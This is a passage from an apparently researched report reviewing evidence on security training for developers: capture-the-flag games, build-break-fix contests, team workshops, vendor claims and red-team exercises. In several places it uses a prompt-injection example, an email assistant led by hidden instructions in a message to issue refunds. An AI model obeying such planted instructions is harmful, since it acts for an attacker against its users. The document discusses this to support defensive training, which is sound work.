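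| Feature | Exercises with it, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Teaches how to use a technique | 30 |
| Some challenges build on earlier ones | 29 |
| Lets players choose challenges to suit their experience | 23 |
| Includes programs of realistic size and complexity | 9 |
| Explains when to use a technique in other settings | 6 |
| Explains why to use it | 5 |
| Asks players to write secure code, and checks it | 5 |
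| Reminds players of relevant things they already know | 2 |

In 19 of the exercises, the only direct feedback was whether the flag was correct. This feedback is fast, but it doesn't help a stuck player work out what she has misunderstood. Hints don't always help either. In the Singapore course, students typically took more than an hour to solve a challenge after opening a hint, and more than a day for some challenges.

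The exercises were weakest on what matters most to developers. XSS-Game, which is explicitly for developers, has them find places where an attacker could insert code into a web page but doesn't explain how to prevent this. Eight organisers said secure code is hard to mark. A program can recognise a correct flag instantly, but checking a repair means trying many possible attacks on it. Nine organisers hadn't considered prompting players to reflect on what they had learned, which could be as simple as asking them to explain why their solution worked.

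Votipka and colleagues recorded whether an exercise used a principle, not whether players learned more as a result. Most of the evidence for the principles comes from other subjects. Their sample included only two contests in which teams attack each other's software, because such contests are rarely open to outsiders. These contests are the exercises most likely to require players to repair software.

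### Whether players improve

Meinsma and colleagues, at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, tried to measure learning during a game. They ran the same three-day event twice, first as a national school competition and then for a group of computer science students. Each day, players got a quiz question and a practical challenge in each of six categories, all meant to introduce the subject. The two events had more than 100 user accounts in total, but only 36 players agreed to take part in the research, 17 from the first event and 19 from the second.

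The researchers found no clear evidence that players improved over time, and players solved more challenges on the first day than on the third. But the challenges changed from day to day. In digital forensics, players had to identify file types on the first day and recover files from a corrupt disk image on the third, so someone could have learned a lot and still solved less. Players may also have got tired or lost interest. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health avoided a similar problem by sending its lures to different employees in different orders, and researchers could likewise give players the same challenges in different orders.

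Solving a challenge also didn't show that a player had learned anything. One player solved everything and reported learning nothing on the first day, perhaps because it was all familiar. Another also reported learning nothing but had left challenges unsolved, perhaps because they were too hard. Of the 19 players who answered a question about how much they had learned, 12 said at least a little, but the answers didn't match how well the players had done. Meinsma and colleagues concluded that to check for learning, researchers still have to talk to players or read their explanations of how they solved the challenges.

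Game scores may still be a reasonable sign of understanding when students do their own work. In the Singapore course, the correlation between game scores and exam marks was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted bonus challenges, probably because so many students had full marks on the rest. Vykopal and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which students who captured more flags tended to get much better marks for written answers on the same challenges. However, none of these correlations shows that the games taught anything, because students who already knew more would do better on both measures.

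### Attacking compared with defending

To find out whether attacking itself helps, researchers have to compare it with equally practical defensive training. Otherwise, any benefit could come from practice in general. Mink (2009) made this comparison in his doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*. He designed two introductory university courses, one on attacks and the other on protective measures. Both combined theory with practical work and covered topics such as network security, software flaws and malware, but many of the exercises differed.

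Mink measured the students' security awareness and knowledge before and after the courses. At the end, the students also took a practical test, and he counted the security holes they found and examined their strategies. He analysed these results by prior knowledge as well as by course, since students who already knew a lot might have done well after either course.

The results tended to favour the attack course, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mink concluded that he would have to repeat the study to collect more data. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, report the same tendency, though they don't mention in their abstract that the result was inconclusive.

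The tendency itself is also open to doubt. Mink had taught attack techniques since 2003 and had co-written the 2005 paper that argued for the approach, so he was testing a method he already favoured. Counting the holes that students find may also give an advantage to those who have practised looking for them. Developers need to build systems with fewer holes, which is a different skill.

A more recent experiment found a clearer benefit, though from hands-on practice in general rather than attacking in particular. Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues, in *Cyber Security Training 2.0*, randomly assigned 28 people to either a theoretical lesson on SQL injection or the same lesson with hands-on exercises added. Everyone answered the same multiple-choice questions before and after. Scores rose by an average of 5.86 points with the exercises and 2.21 without them, a statistically significant difference.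 Some of the advantage may come from the extra time that the group with exercises spent on the topic.

The reported gain of 5.86 points is impossible on the test the paper describes, which has five questions worth one point each. The original study also covered a second kind of attack, so the published figures may combine two tests.

AI developers will face attacks that their course didn't cover, so the most important result for them is whether the training transfers to new situations. Huber and colleagues tested this with a single question about an unfamiliar situation. The average gain was 0.79 points with the exercises and 0.64 without them, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.286). If the two groups were the same size, each had 14 people, and the group with the exercises gained 11 points in total while the other gained 9. A two-point gap can't show whether practice helps people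 with new attacks. The researchers didn't retest anyone later, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted.

### Confidence and novelty

Playing the attacker can change how people feel about security in under an hour. In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues had 34 office workers with no professional background in IT break into a fictional company, using real hacking tools and a step-by-step guide. They first got into an old application that nobody had updated. There they found out-of-date passwords and used the pattern in one person's to work out that person's current password. The whole study took a median of 54 minutes.

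The participants answered questions on a scale of 1 to 7 before and after the exercise. Their average rating of how likely a security breach was rose from 5.07 to 6.23, and their confidence in their ability to deal with threats rose from 5.00 to 5.59. Their intention to follow their employer's security policy rose less, from 6.13 to 6.44, but it had little room to go higher. They also rated security measures as slightly more of a burden (4.50, up from 4.06), which could make them less likely to follow the policy in practice. The researchers didn't test whether this last change was more than chance.

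All of these are people's own reports, given right after the exercise. The study didn't measure whether anyone later updated their software or chose better passwords, and it had no control group. After an hour on a security exercise, people can also easily guess which answers the researchers want.

Enthusiasm may also wear off. *Gamified Cybersecurity Initiatives* (Gwenhure and Nam, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of security training that used game elements such as points and leaderboards. Most of the programmes were short, and the studies assessed them while the game was still new to the players. The studies mostly didn't examine long-term changes in behaviour, and many were unclear about how long the training had lasted. Gwenhure and Nam say the excitement typically fades after about four weeks. Many capture-the-flag events last only hours or days, so a survey at the end can't distinguish a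 lasting interest in security from the appeal of a new game.

Game elements can also do harm. The review found that leaderboards and time pressure, which are common in capture-the-flag contests, often made people anxious or caused them to lose interest. Gwenhure and Nam also describe an experiment in which employees whose workplace training had a few game elements remembered more and made fewer errors than those whose training had many. A course for developers could keep the challenges and drop the public ranking.

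### Who plays

People usually choose to enter capture-the-flag contests, and those who do are often already interested in security and good at it. If players know more than non-players afterwards, they may have known more before the game began. Testing both groups beforehand helps account for this difference, but players may also be more motivated and might have learned more from any course.

A game can also seem to work because the weaker players leave. Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I'm trying to learn…and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, who observed 37 beginners trying to exploit vulnerable programs, note that beginners often become frustrated and quit. In an invented example, a contest starts with 40 experienced players, who solve 80% of the challenges, and 60 beginners, who solve 30%, so the average is 50%. If half of the beginners drop out after the first day and nobody learns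 anything, the average on the second day is:

(40 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.3) / 70 ≈ 0.59

The average has risen by 9 percentage points. An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing each player's later results with that player's earlier ones, but the comparison still leaves out the people who quit.

Selection can also make a game look worse than it is. The instructor at the second Hague event reported that some students had solved everything, but none of them had agreed to take part in the research, so the data left out some of the strongest players.

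The Singapore course is a better guide to how ordinary learners respond, because the games were part of the coursework and only two of the participants had played one before. But only 37 of the 120 students joined the study, and 16 of those answered the final survey. The 13 who preferred games were 11% of the class. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that those who didn't answer may have liked the games less.

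A compulsory course for AI developers will include people who would never have entered a contest. They may enjoy it less than volunteers do and be more likely to give up, but they may also have more to learn. In the SQL injection experiment, people in the exercise group with less than six years of IT experience gained 6.42 points, compared with 5.86 for the whole group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

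## Whether practice in attacking helps people build secure software

In a build-break-fix contest, teams write software, attack each other's software and then repair their own. Unlike ordinary capture-the-flag games, these contests record how well the same people both build and attack, so they are a good place to look for signs that practice in attacking makes people better builders. So far, they offer better evidence that good builders make good attackers than that practice in attacking improves building.

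### How the contests work

The best-studied contest series is Build It, Break It, Fix It. A 2019 paper of the same name by Parker, Hicks and colleagues analysed three contests from 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in total. Most contestants had just finished a series of online security courses, and the rest were university students. Contestants had been programming for about nine years on average.

Each phase lasted about two weeks. In the build phase, teams wrote a program to a specification and earned 50 points for each required test it passed. They could earn up to 50 more on each performance test, depending on how they compared with the best and worst entries. If the fastest program took 2 seconds and the slowest 10, a program that took 4 seconds would earn:

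50 × (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 37.5

In the break phase, teams could read the source code of every program that had passed the required tests. To claim a bug, they had to submit a test case that demonstrated it, which the organisers' software checked. A security flaw was worth 100 points, a crash that violated memory safety 50 and an ordinary bug 25, and the builders lost the same amount. If four teams found the same security flaw, they got 25 points each, which gave teams a reason to look for flaws that others would miss.

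In the fix phase, builders repaired their programs. If one repair stopped several attacks, the attacks must have used the same flaw, and the builders lost points for it only once.

One task was to build a secure log for an art gallery. Teams wrote one program that recorded people entering and leaving rooms, and another that answered questions such as who was in room 1. Both programs needed a secret token. The attacker could copy and edit the log file but didn't have the token. Teams had to stop the attacker from reading the log or changing it unnoticed.

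Encryption keeps the log private. To detect changes, a program can add an authentication code, a short value calculated from the data and a secret key. If someone edits the data, the code no longer matches and the program reports an error. Many teams left out the authentication code, and others gave each record its own, which makes it faster to add new records.

Suppose Fred steals a painting from room 1 of a gallery whose log has a separate code for each record. He can't forge a record, but he can delete the one showing him enter the room, and the remaining records will still have valid codes. To prove this attack worked, a rival team submitted the edited log and a query about it. The organisers' software ran the query with the correct token, and the attack counted if the program gave a wrong answer instead of an error.

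The fix is to calculate one code for the whole file. One successful team did this from the start, using an existing cryptography library. But the program then has to process the whole file whenever it adds a record, so teams had to choose between earning guaranteed points for speed and avoiding a possible loss of 100 points later.

### Good builders and good attackers

Of the 141 teams in the break phase, 115 had built a program that qualified. These teams found, on average, about four more security bugs than the other 26, after adjusting for team size and contest (95% interval 0.1 to 7.9, p = 0.045). The two groups did not differ significantly in total break score, which also counted ordinary bugs.

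Building a log may well teach people where others will cut corners. But 18 of the 26 teams had tried to build a program and failed to qualify, so they may simply have been weaker programmers. Parker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and describe all their results as correlations because they didn't assign anything at random.

Even if building did help these teams attack, this wouldn't show that attacking helps people build. Every team submitted its program before it attacked anyone else's, so the attacks came too late to improve its own. To find out whether attacking had taught the teams to build better, the researchers would have needed to give them a second program to write.

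In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos compared the attack and defence programs that 75 students had written for a security course. Students who wrote good defences could also write effective attacks, but those who wrote effective attacks could not necessarily write good defences. Hooshangi and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that students may benefit more from an emphasis on defence. Mink and Greifeneder's inconclusive comparison of courses leaned towards teaching attack, but it tested students' knowledge and their ability to find security holes, and did not have them build anything.

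One assignment shows why people who can attack may still struggle to defend. Cappos and Weiss (2014), in *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors*, had students write a program to stop anyone from putting the letters MZ, an old marker for executable files, at the start of a file. The obvious solution is to reject any text that begins with MZ, but an attacker can get around this by writing Z in the second position and then M in the first. In earlier classes, other students found a flaw in about 80% of the defences, and most instructors who tried the assignment made errors too.

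Cappos and Weiss also gave one class a quiz before and after the assignment. On a question about the purpose of such a defence, 16 of the 21 students who first answered wrongly later answered correctly. The question had only three possible answers, so about seven of the 21 would have got it right by guessing. The quiz also didn't test whether the students could now write a better defence.

### Programming language as a rival explanation

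A team's choice of programming language was more strongly associated with security than any measure of experience the contests recorded. Parker and colleagues report that programs in C or C++ were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in statically typed safe languages such as Java and Go. C and C++ give programmers direct control over memory, and a mistake can let an attacker crash the program or take it over. Before a program runs, the safe languages check how it uses data, and they prevent most memory errors.

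The figure is an odds ratio, so "11 times as likely" exaggerates the difference. Rivals found a security flaw in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++, or 81%. If programs in the safer languages were 11 times less likely to have one, only about 7% would. Dividing the odds of 17 to 4 by 11 instead gives about 28%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the statistical model also adjusts for other factors, such as the team's task. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 50.

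Teams chose their own languages, so those that picked C may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about speed. Before the attacks, the C teams scored about 113 points more than teams using the safer languages, mainly because their programs performed better. This lead was slightly larger than the penalty for a single security flaw.

A safer language also removes only some kinds of flaw. In the secure log contest, five of the nine C or C++ programs had a security flaw. All five had a memory crash, which was the only security flaw in three of them. In another contest, teams built a cash machine and a bank that had to communicate safely over a network an attacker controlled. None of the seven C or C++ programs had a memory crash, but all seven had other security flaws. A safer language wouldn't have fixed a design that let an attacker record a deposit message and resend it to credit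 the account twice.

Libraries could help with these design problems. Successful teams often used cryptography libraries that offered few settings to get wrong. A third task was to build a database with different permissions for different users. Few suitable libraries existed for this, and most teams wrote their own permission checks. The best teams put the checks in a single function instead of repeating them for each command.

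A safer language or library protects the work of developers who have forgotten their training or never had any, so an organisation with a limited budget might do better to change its tools first. But training could also lead developers to choose better tools. A study that compares trained and untrained teams should therefore record which languages and libraries each team used. If the trained teams already used a safer language, researchers could mistake the effect of the language for an effect of the training.

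Tools for finding flaws helped the attackers less. The 34 break teams that used automated analysis, or tested programs with large numbers of unusual inputs, had no clear advantage over those that relied on reading and manual testing. These tools mostly found crashes, while most security flaws in the contests were design errors. That result is a decade old, and entrants to the US defence research agency's AI Cyber Challenge have since had to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help, as *PatchIsland* (2026) describes. Developers' work has changed too, and *Beyond AI Delegation* (2026) argues that secure-coding courses should now teach code review because students will work with AI assistants that often suggest insecure code.

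### Conceptual errors and simple mistakes

*Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) examines the kinds of flaw that teams left in 94 programs from four of the contests, including the three that Parker and colleagues had analysed. Over six months, the researchers studied 866 successful attacks and searched the programs for flaws that the contestants had missed. They identified 182 separate flaws.

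| Kind of flaw | Example | Programs with at least one | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing protection | Encrypting the log but adding nothing to detect changes | 47 (50%) | 72 |
| Misunderstanding | Using a fixed value where the encryption needs a random one | 53 (56%) | 71 |
| Simple mistake | Checking for repeated messages but forgetting to record earlier ones | 20 (21%) | 39 |

Votipka and colleagues attribute both missing protections and misunderstandings to gaps in security knowledge. Together, these conceptual errors appeared in 78% of the programs. An AI developer would make a conceptual error by letting an email assistant issue refunds without approval, unaware that an email can contain instructions. Writing an approval step but forgetting to switch it on would be a simple mistake.

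The teams knew something about security. Only 6% of the secure log programs had no encryption, but 31% had no authentication code. The specification made it obvious that the log had to be private, but teams had to work out for themselves that encryption doesn't prevent tampering. One team chose a library that would have detected changes automatically, then turned this feature off to make the program faster.

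About three quarters of the teams entered the contest as the last part of an online course series, which lasted 24 weeks according to a shorter account of the research, *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020). The lectures had covered every protection the tasks required, but 55% of the teams from the course still left out at least one of the less obvious ones.

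The researchers found no difference in flaws between teams from the course and other teams, or between more and less experienced developers. They conclude that experience and traditional security training have "at most, a small impact". That conclusion is too strong, because the groups differed in many ways besides the course. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether training people to attack helps, because teams attacked each other's programs only after they had submitted their own.

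### What the attacks revealed

Rivals exploited 38 of the 39 simple mistakes (97%) and about 102 of the 143 conceptual errors (71%). Conceptual errors were often harder to find, because rivals had to understand the builder's approach, or harder to turn into a working attack. For example, 26 programs used a fixed value where they needed an unpredictable one, and rivals exploited only 12 of these.

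Attacks therefore give builders less reliable feedback about the errors they most need to learn from. A team whose program survived might conclude that its design was sound, even if its rivals had simply run out of time or skill. One team's log had no protection against changes, yet nobody exploited this. An attacker would have had to alter the encrypted file so that it still decrypted to correctly formatted data, which could have taken many attempts.

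Attackers missed more of the conceptual errors than of other flaws, but conceptual errors were so common that they still accounted for nearly three quarters of the flaws that rivals exploited. Most of what builders could learn from the attacks was therefore about these errors.

The builders also got unusually thorough feedback, because an average of 27 teams per contest examined their programs with full access to the source code. An AI developer whose colleagues spend an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot will learn about fewer of its weaknesses. In many attack exercises, participants attack a system that the organisers built, so they get no feedback on their own designs.

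### What builders did with reported flaws

Builders can learn from an attack only if they act on it, and in the early contests many didn't. Repairs addressed 23% of the valid bug reports in the secure log contest, 38% in the cash machine contest and 45% in the database contest. Many teams repaired nothing. Some were probably too far behind to win, and students from the online course may already have had enough points to pass. For the database contest, the organisers offered prizes to teams outside the top three, but this didn't lead to more repairs.

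Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the How and the Why*, followed 14 student teams more closely in a three-week university course. The teams built a smart-home controller, then attacked other teams' controllers while repairing their own. They lost points for every 24 hours that a reported flaw went unrepaired. They also explained their changes in writing, so the researchers could often tell why a flaw had appeared and how the team had understood it.

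| Kind of flaw | Present after building | Rivals exploited | Builders then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing protection | 29 | 20 | 13 |
| Misunderstanding | 25 | 17 | 14 |
| Simple mistake | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Total | 79 | 59 | 40 |

Builders repaired about two thirds of the flaws that rivals had exploited and none of the 20 that rivals had missed. The paper's text gives the number of repairs as 30, but its other totals support 40. Builders were far more successful at repairing flaws caused by misunderstandings once someone had pointed them out. One team edited the code around such a flaw twice without noticing it, and repaired it only after a rival's attack.

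Teams left nine of the 22 simple mistakes unfixed, although these should have been the easiest to fix. Rivals had exploited five of the mistakes on the last day, and some teams were busy with harder problems. One team could have fixed its program by adding one line that called a function it had already written.

Missing protections could take much more work to fix. Some teams had written separate permission checks for each command, so adding a forgotten rule would have meant rewriting checks throughout the program. An attack after the build phase could reveal what was missing, but by then adding it took a lot of work. The four teams with the most detailed designs accounted for only one of the protections still missing after the build phase. However, detailed designs did not prevent misunderstandings, because teams tended to keep following a design even when it was wrong.

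The course also provided a little evidence of transfer. After a rival exploited a misunderstanding about permissions in one team's program, the team fixed it and began testing other programs for the same flaw, which it had learned to recognise in code it hadn't written. The course ended there, so it is unknown whether the team would have avoided the flaw in its next program.

Four teams tested their rivals' programs thoroughly but had not done so for their own. Fulton and colleagues take this as evidence that the teams had lacked time or motivation rather than knowledge. The teams may also have learned how to test from attacking, since they attacked after building their own programs. If Fulton and colleagues are right, an employer could get some of the benefit without training by giving developers time to attack their own product before release.

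### From contests to real products

None of these studies had a control group that built two programs in succession without security training or attack practice. The contests can show what goes wrong in people's programs and which flaws rivals find, but not how much safer anyone's next program will be. Votipka and colleagues recommended studying how contestants do in later contests, which would help, but people who choose to enter twice are probably keener than those who don't, and they would also have had more practice in building software.

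The 94 programs that Votipka and colleagues studied were small, with a median length of about 700 to 1,500 lines, depending on the task. Complexity seems to matter most for simple mistakes, which were 6.7 times as common in the database task as in the simpler cash machine task. Simple mistakes may therefore make up a larger share of the flaws in a commercial product than in the contests.

Contestants also wrote their programs from scratch and chose their own tools, while developers at work often have to modify old code in a language that someone else chose. Some of these developers have security specialists to advise them, which could prevent many conceptual errors. The contest tasks were about cryptography and permissions. An AI developer has to decide what a model may read and do, and there may be no library that makes that decision.

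In one respect, the contests probably make developers look better than they are. Contestants knew that security counted and that rivals would attack their programs within weeks. If they still left out protections they had recently been taught, developers with a deadline and no rivals would probably leave out more.

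## Security training for software developers at work

Most professional developers may never get any training in writing secure code. For *Training Developers to Code Securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) asked 962 people in 59 countries who regularly write code whether anyone at work had ever offered them training in software security or privacy. Of these, 51.5% said no, 39.6% said yes, and the rest said the question didn't apply to them.

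Of the 381 people who answered "yes", only 220, or 22.9% of the whole sample, described training in how to write secure code. Another 40 described general security training, such as how to avoid phishing, 27 described courses on privacy alone, and 75 left the description blank. Counting those 75 as trained in secure coding would raise the share to about 31%. The researchers recruited people largely through social media and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent developers in general. People who volunteer for a survey about secure coding probably care about it more than most developers do, which would make the true share lower.

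Some developers can't attend the training they are offered. At least five respondents said so, including one who "ended up not going to it due to project pressures". Another complained that an online platform covered problems irrelevant to the team, although six others praised the same product. In the invented example at the start, 80% of 100 developers completed a course, and training removed eight weaknesses. If only 22.9% had completed it, training would have removed about two.

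### Workshops for whole teams

In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues wanted to help teams without access to a security specialist. They ran about six hours of workshops over three months at each of three organisations. In the first session, developers played a game about choosing security improvements. In the second, they listed who might attack their own product, how, and what they could do about it. Shorter monthly meetings then reminded them about security. The facilitator spent less than two working days on each organisation.

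Two of the three teams changed how they worked. The first, at a company of about 50 people, had thought of security as improving its own code line by line. After the workshops, it added an automatic check for known flaws in the outside components it used. It also realised that some of its customers competed with each other and might try to see each other's data, so it began checking permissions. The second team, a tiny non-profit start-up, improved the security of its laptops and began its next project by listing possible threats. The third, a group of experienced developers at a multinational, made no changes that the researchers could attribute to the workshops, mainly because its security was already good.

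A year later, the first team still used the automatic check, though it had never cleared all the warnings. It had stopped its regular reviews of common web flaws because it had no time to fix what people found. It had also abandoned an exercise of its own in which one developer secretly planted flaws to see if reviewers would catch them. Colleagues had accused someone who made a genuine mistake of planting it. The start-up had kept more of its new habits, perhaps because it had made them part of its routine. Its code-review form now included security, and new students did a threat exercise when they joined a project. The third team didn't respond to requests for another interview.

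All these results come from what participants said in interviews and workshops. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain the teams used the techniques or that the code became more secure. Yet they also claim "proof" of long-term improvements in code security, although nobody had examined the code. The study had no comparison team, and the lead author ran the workshops and had invented the game.

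The paper describes two earlier attempts by other researchers that failed. In one, a consultant attacked a product to test it, then held a workshop for 37 people who worked on it. This achieved little, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered little help in solving them. In the other, consultants challenged a team of about 15 developers and taught them about their product's security issues. The developers were under pressure to add features, and their usual way of organising work left no room for a goal like "improve security". A course in attacking AI systems could fail for the same reasons if it ends when the attack succeeds, or if developers return to a schedule with no time for fixes.

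*A Passion for Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2021) describes a larger trial with over 80 developers at eight organisations. This time the organisations' own staff led the workshops, after an hour or two of preparation. The researchers also added a session in which developers practised presenting security improvements as benefits to customers, since product managers often decide what developers spend their time on. One web company responded by offering its clients gold, silver and bronze security packages.

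The researchers interviewed participants before the workshops and again about three months after the start. They rated each group's use of a practice from 0, if nobody mentioned it, to 4, if the team did it on every new project. Four of the eight groups became much better at assessing threats. Four made notable progress in involving product managers in security decisions, and two made some. The groups with the least security expertise improved most, though they had the most room to improve on the scale.

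The interviewers didn't ask directly about each practice, to avoid influencing the answers. But people who have recently spent five hours discussing threats may be more likely to mention them, even if their work hasn't changed. The trial also didn't measure whether the products became more secure, so it is better evidence that workshops get teams to discuss security than that they remove vulnerabilities.

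### Games for developers

The engineering company Siemens trains its developers with a game called CyberSecurity Challenges, which combines attack and defence. *Reflections on Training Next-Gen Industry Workforce on Secure Software Development* (Espinha Gasiba, Iosif and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-day version for 16 trainees aged 18 to 25, who were not yet professional developers. The trainees spent the first half of each day on theory, then played the game with help from coaches.

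In the attack challenges, players broke into a deliberately vulnerable web application or looked for passwords and memory errors in small programs. In the defence challenges, they had to find the flaw in a piece of code and rewrite it so that it was secure and still worked. Each solution earned a code that players exchanged for points on a dashboard. At the end, the coaches explained the solutions to some challenges. The game includes practice in repairing software, which most online hacking exercises reviewed earlier leave out.

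The researchers asked the trainees how interesting and difficult the challenges were and how much they had learned, but didn't test what they could do afterwards. The ratings are also unreliable. The paper gives the web attacks an average of 4.8 out of 5 for interest, but also reports that 20% of the ratings were 1 or 2, 33% were 3 and 47% were 4 or 5, which would make the average at most about 3.7.

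A pilot study at Dropbox, the file-storage company, is more informative because it looked at developers' ordinary work after an attack game. *Toward a Field Study on the Impact of Hacking Competitions* (Votipka, Hu and colleagues, 2018) followed a week-long capture-the-flag contest there. For six weeks, 28 developers, 12 of whom had played, filled in short surveys about which issues they had considered when writing recent code, and why. The surveys didn't single out security, so the answers could show whether developers thought of it without prompting.

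Players had considered security in 19% of their changes to how the software worked, compared with 13% for non-players. They were also more likely to mention hackers as a reason and to seek help from outside their team. However, only 17 of the 124 changes involved security. If the percentages are shares of each group's changes, the players' 19% must be either three changes out of 16 or four out of 21, so one or two different answers could have erased the gap.

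The study also found that one of 18 players and two of 17 non-players later had code flagged for a possible security problem. Four players warned the security team about a potential vulnerability. Before and after the contest, the researchers asked seven players to find four known vulnerabilities in a copy of Dropbox's code and write a secure program. Scores rose on average, and rose more for those who had done well in the game. But the developers had chosen whether to play, and the test had no comparison group. Votipka and colleagues describe the study as a small pilot with methodological problems they planned to fix. Its design is more useful than its results because it measures what developers think about while they work on something else.

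### Vulnerabilities in a working product

In his master's thesis from Tallinn, *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training*, Šmarjov (2020) counted vulnerabilities in a real product. The company he studied had about 300 software engineers and ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Between 2015 and 2019, the company paid $366,100 for 522 valid reports.

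The company had introduced two security measures. One was an exercise in which teams defended a small network of web services against attacks, so the developers didn't practise attacking. The other was a standard list of 202 secure-coding checks for teams to go through before finishing a project. Šmarjov matched the bug reports to 78 projects on the company's web application, and 25 of them had at least one reported flaw.

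| Projects | Number | With at least one reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Checklist not completed | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Project leader trained | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Project leader not trained | 28 | 13 (46%) |

The checklist and a trained leader appear almost equally effective. The odds of a reported flaw were 2.92 times higher without the checklist (95% interval about 1.1 to 7.8) and 2.74 times higher without a trained leader (about 1.0 to 7.4). Both estimates are very imprecise. Šmarjov reports p-values of 0.030 and 0.042, but a common correction for small samples raises them to about 0.054 and 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

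The thesis nevertheless concludes that the checklist improved every measure, while training affected only the "distribution" of vulnerabilities, meaning whether a project had any reported flaws. That is arguably the result that matters most. The checklist's supposed advantage comes from the 25 projects that had flaws. Among these, projects with a completed checklist had less severe flaws and the company paid less in rewards for them, while training made no significant difference. With only 12 or 13 projects in each training group, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit from training.

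The company also didn't assign the training or the checklist at random. Careful teams may have been more likely to complete the checklist, and Šmarjov excluded checklists that staff admitted they had filled in wrongly or without considering each item, which probably made the remaining checklist teams look more careful than average. Later projects may also have been more likely to have a checklist and a trained leader, since the company introduced the training in 2017 and the checklist in 2018. Outside researchers had less time to find flaws in later projects before the data ended in December 2019, so those projects could have had fewer reports even if their code was no better. The analysis doesn't adjust for this difference in time, and counts of reported flaws have other biases too.

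Project size can easily distort the findings. Each additional trained developer on a project was associated with 0.58 more reported flaws, but projects where a larger share of the developers were trained had fewer. Šmarjov suggests that bigger teams write more code, which leaves more places for flaws.

The thesis is weak evidence that either measure works, and even weaker evidence that checklists work better than training. But it shows that a company can link its training records to flaws that outsiders find months later, without asking developers to judge their own work.

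### Figures from companies that sell training

Vendors often report much larger benefits. Dark Reading's *Study* (2013) covered research by Denim Group, a professional services firm that quizzed about 600 developers before and after giving them a course in secure development. The average score rose from 59% to 74%, or by a little over two questions out of 15. The developers also reported 70% fewer vulnerabilities in their applications.

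To make that estimate, developers would have to know how many vulnerabilities they had created before and after the course, including those they never noticed. If a developer used to find ten flaws a year in her code and now finds three, she may be writing safer code or looking less carefully. Developers who have just finished a course may also want to believe that it helped. The firm's chief executive used the results to argue that good training reduces vulnerabilities, but Dark Reading mentions no control group.

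In the quiz, most of the developers could recognise a common web vulnerability but couldn't say how to fix it. A course that teaches only attacks could similarly leave AI developers able to spot a prompt injection but unsure how to limit the damage.

More recent marketing uses larger samples. Secure Code Warrior's *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure by Design Upskilling Initiatives* cites over 20 million data points from more than 250,000 learners as evidence that training reduces vulnerabilities. The company sells the platform that the survey respondent found irrelevant and six others liked. A large sample makes an average more precise, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the same developers would have written without the training.

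### Training compared with reminders and safer tools

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues found no earlier research that focused on whether training makes developers' code more secure. Searches found no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that counted vulnerabilities in production code after such training. The 2026 study of twelve developers working with AI counted weaknesses only in code written for the experiment.

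Studies that looked at training as a side question have conflicting results, sometimes within a single study. Ryan and colleagues point to a laboratory study that reports in its text that developers who had taken security classes did better, but gives a correlation of −0.313 in its table, which would mean they did somewhat worse. They also challenge the conclusion from the build-break-fix contests that training has at most a small impact. An earlier analysis of the contests had found a fairly large difference associated with the security course, but with a p-value of 0.086, that result is too uncertain to settle the question either way.

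Some researchers think developers need reminders about security more than lessons. The laboratory study with the contradictory figures, which had 47 participants, attributed vulnerabilities mainly to developers' focus on normal use and the low priority they gave to security. It recommended reminding developers about security at the points in their work where it matters.

Experiments on storing passwords offer stronger support for reminders. Many of the students, freelancers and professional developers who took part did not apply what they knew about security until they were asked to. The odds that developers stored passwords securely were up to 30 times higher when they were asked for secure code. If 10% did so without being asked (an invented figure), odds 30 times higher would mean about 77% did so when asked. The choice of software library had a much smaller effect.

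Developers still need training, since a reminder helps only people who know what to do or can find out. Storing passwords is also a familiar problem with a standard solution, whereas a developer told to "make this AI assistant secure" may not realise that she should restrict what it can do after it reads a customer's email. A more specific prompt, such as "Which actions can the assistant take without a person's approval?", would rely less on her memory, but someone has to know enough about the attacks to write it.

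Safer tools could reduce the need for security training. Ryan and colleagues quote a 2008 argument that building protection into the technology, and making developers use it, is better than relying on teaching them to write secure code. They agree that such tools matter but argue that developers still need to understand the security of the tools they use. Searches found no experiment that directly compared training with checklists, prompts during code review or safer default libraries in developers' ordinary work, so an employer can't yet tell which would prevent the most vulnerabilities for the same money.

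## Red-team exercises and whether their findings get fixed

Besides training its developers or giving them safer tools, an employer can pay skilled attackers to test the product. Such a red-team exercise can make systems safer because developers can fix the flaws it uncovers, and because the people who built or defended the system can learn something they will use next time.

Developers can fix a red-team finding without learning from it, or learn from it without fixing it. Suppose testers discover that an email assistant will refund anyone who hides an instruction in a message. An engineer might add an approval step because her manager assigned her the task, never understand the attack, and repeat the mistake in her next product. Another team might understand the attack but have no time to change a product that has already shipped. Researchers would need to both count repairs and quiz developers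 to detect both outcomes.

### From scope to retest

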